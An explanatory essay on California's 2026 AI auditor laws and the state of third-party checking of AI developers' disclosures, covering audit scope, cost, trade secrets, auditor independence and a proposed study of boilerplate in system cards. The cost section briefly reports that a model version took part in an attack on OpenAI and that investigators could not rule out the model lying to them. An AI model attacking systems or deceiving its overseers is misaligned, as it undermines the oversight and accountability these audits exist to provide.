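In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts on private AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered auditors from doing covered audits from that date (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

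Neither act guarantees that anyone will check a system card. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which includes earlier versions of the bill, shows that the act does not require developers to undergo an audit. Legislators also changed what an audit covers, from whether a model met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements to the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could approve a company's procedure for writing system cards without rerunning any of the tests in them.

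Another change reduced the risk that audits would become purely symbolic. Early versions of the act would have given a certified developer a defence against lawsuits over harm, and later versions a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it, so courts still have to examine what the developer did.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the laws a first step towards a system with more required audits. She told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined standard. AB 2013 uses the phrase "high-level summary", which hardly provides such a standard.

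### "Trust but verify"

The idea behind SB 53 came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer guidance on putting this into practice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They argue that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also consider the level of detail in safety frameworks an important early choice for the state.

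So far, developers have to publish, but the state has no general duty to compare what they publish with their records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out what such checking would require. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. Even the best current assessments do not draw extensively on non-public information, which assessors would need to find selective disclosure.

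### Cost, trade secrets and independence

Thorough checks can be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation took six days instead of the planned two. An AI model read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents.

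But $400,000 is only 0.08% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. A register, an archive and a search of court records would cost far less than an investigation like METR's, and random sampling limits the number of full audits. Governments also have to pay for supervision. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. For a small developer, a full audit could cost more than the model earns, so a regulator would need to start with simpler checks.

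Developers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a serious argument against publishing a complete list of data sources, but a weaker one against showing the list to an official or auditor bound to secrecy. The auditor could publish a finding on each claim and keep the evidence confidential. Companies also sometimes overstate what they need to hide. For example, OpenAI's EU summaries give size ranges that its California statement omits, so it was evidently able to publish them.

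Confidential checking requires the public to trust the auditor. In METR's investigation, OpenAI supplied free computing credits. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit.

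A strict separation would also be hard to achieve, because so few people have the necessary expertise. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. These moves show how easily experts pass between developers, researchers and government, though they do not show that the report is biased.

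Regulators could choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work. Publishing every auditor's pass rate would also help, because a certificate that 99% of developers receive gives readers at most 0.08 bits of information, even if the auditor is honest.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would have to distinguish developers that have nothing specific to report from those that withhold specific facts. Existing document audits mostly cannot do this, because the researchers see only what the developers published.

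The sample should include every general-purpose model that companies release in the EU over two years, even those without a summary, because leaving them out would hide failures to file. For each model, researchers would collect the training-content summary, the California statement and any system card, and archive every version.

Before reading these documents, the researchers would ask copyright lawyers, engineers who choose models and safety specialists which facts they need. One starting point is the European Commission's stated aim that copyright owners be able to assess what types of content a provider used and how far the provider respected the conditions for text and data mining. Auditors with confidential access would then check which of those facts each developer had on record.

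The study would use four main measures:

- **Disclosure:** the share of needed facts on record that appear in the documents.
- **Recognition:** the number of correct pairs when experts match ten cards to ten models, one field at a time.
- **Accuracy:** the share of randomly chosen statements that agree with the developer's records.
- **Revision:** the share of important changes that the developer announced.

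Researchers should fix the cut-offs before they see any results. These are reasonable ones:

| Measure | Supports the boilerplate prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed facts on record that appear in the documents | Less than 25% | More than 75% |
| Average correct pairs out of ten | Fewer than 2 | More than 5 |

The level of the matching score matters more than its statistical significance. Over 100 attempts, an average of 1.3 correct pairs would be three standard errors above chance, but the cards would still be nearly useless.

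To test whether official checks reduce generic answers, the AI Office could then randomly choose half of each provider's free-text fields and announce that it will compare those answers with internal records. With 30 providers and 20 fields each, each group would have 300 answers. If 50% of the answers selected for checking were generic, compared with 62% of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, although answers from the same provider are not fully independent. The office would have to keep its right to check the other fields so that providers did not treat them as exempt.

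Which fields developers fill in with generic answers would help explain why they do it. If they were specific about test results but generic about data sources, legal risk would be a likely reason. If they were just as generic about intended uses, where a specific answer carries little risk, habit or lack of effort would be more likely. If the announced checks did not reduce generic answers, the expected fines might be too small to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit.

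Low accuracy would change how to read all the other results. Developers might fill every field with details and still mislead readers, as many app developers did with Apple's privacy labels. The prediction of boilerplate would then be wrong, but the documents would be no more useful than boilerplate.
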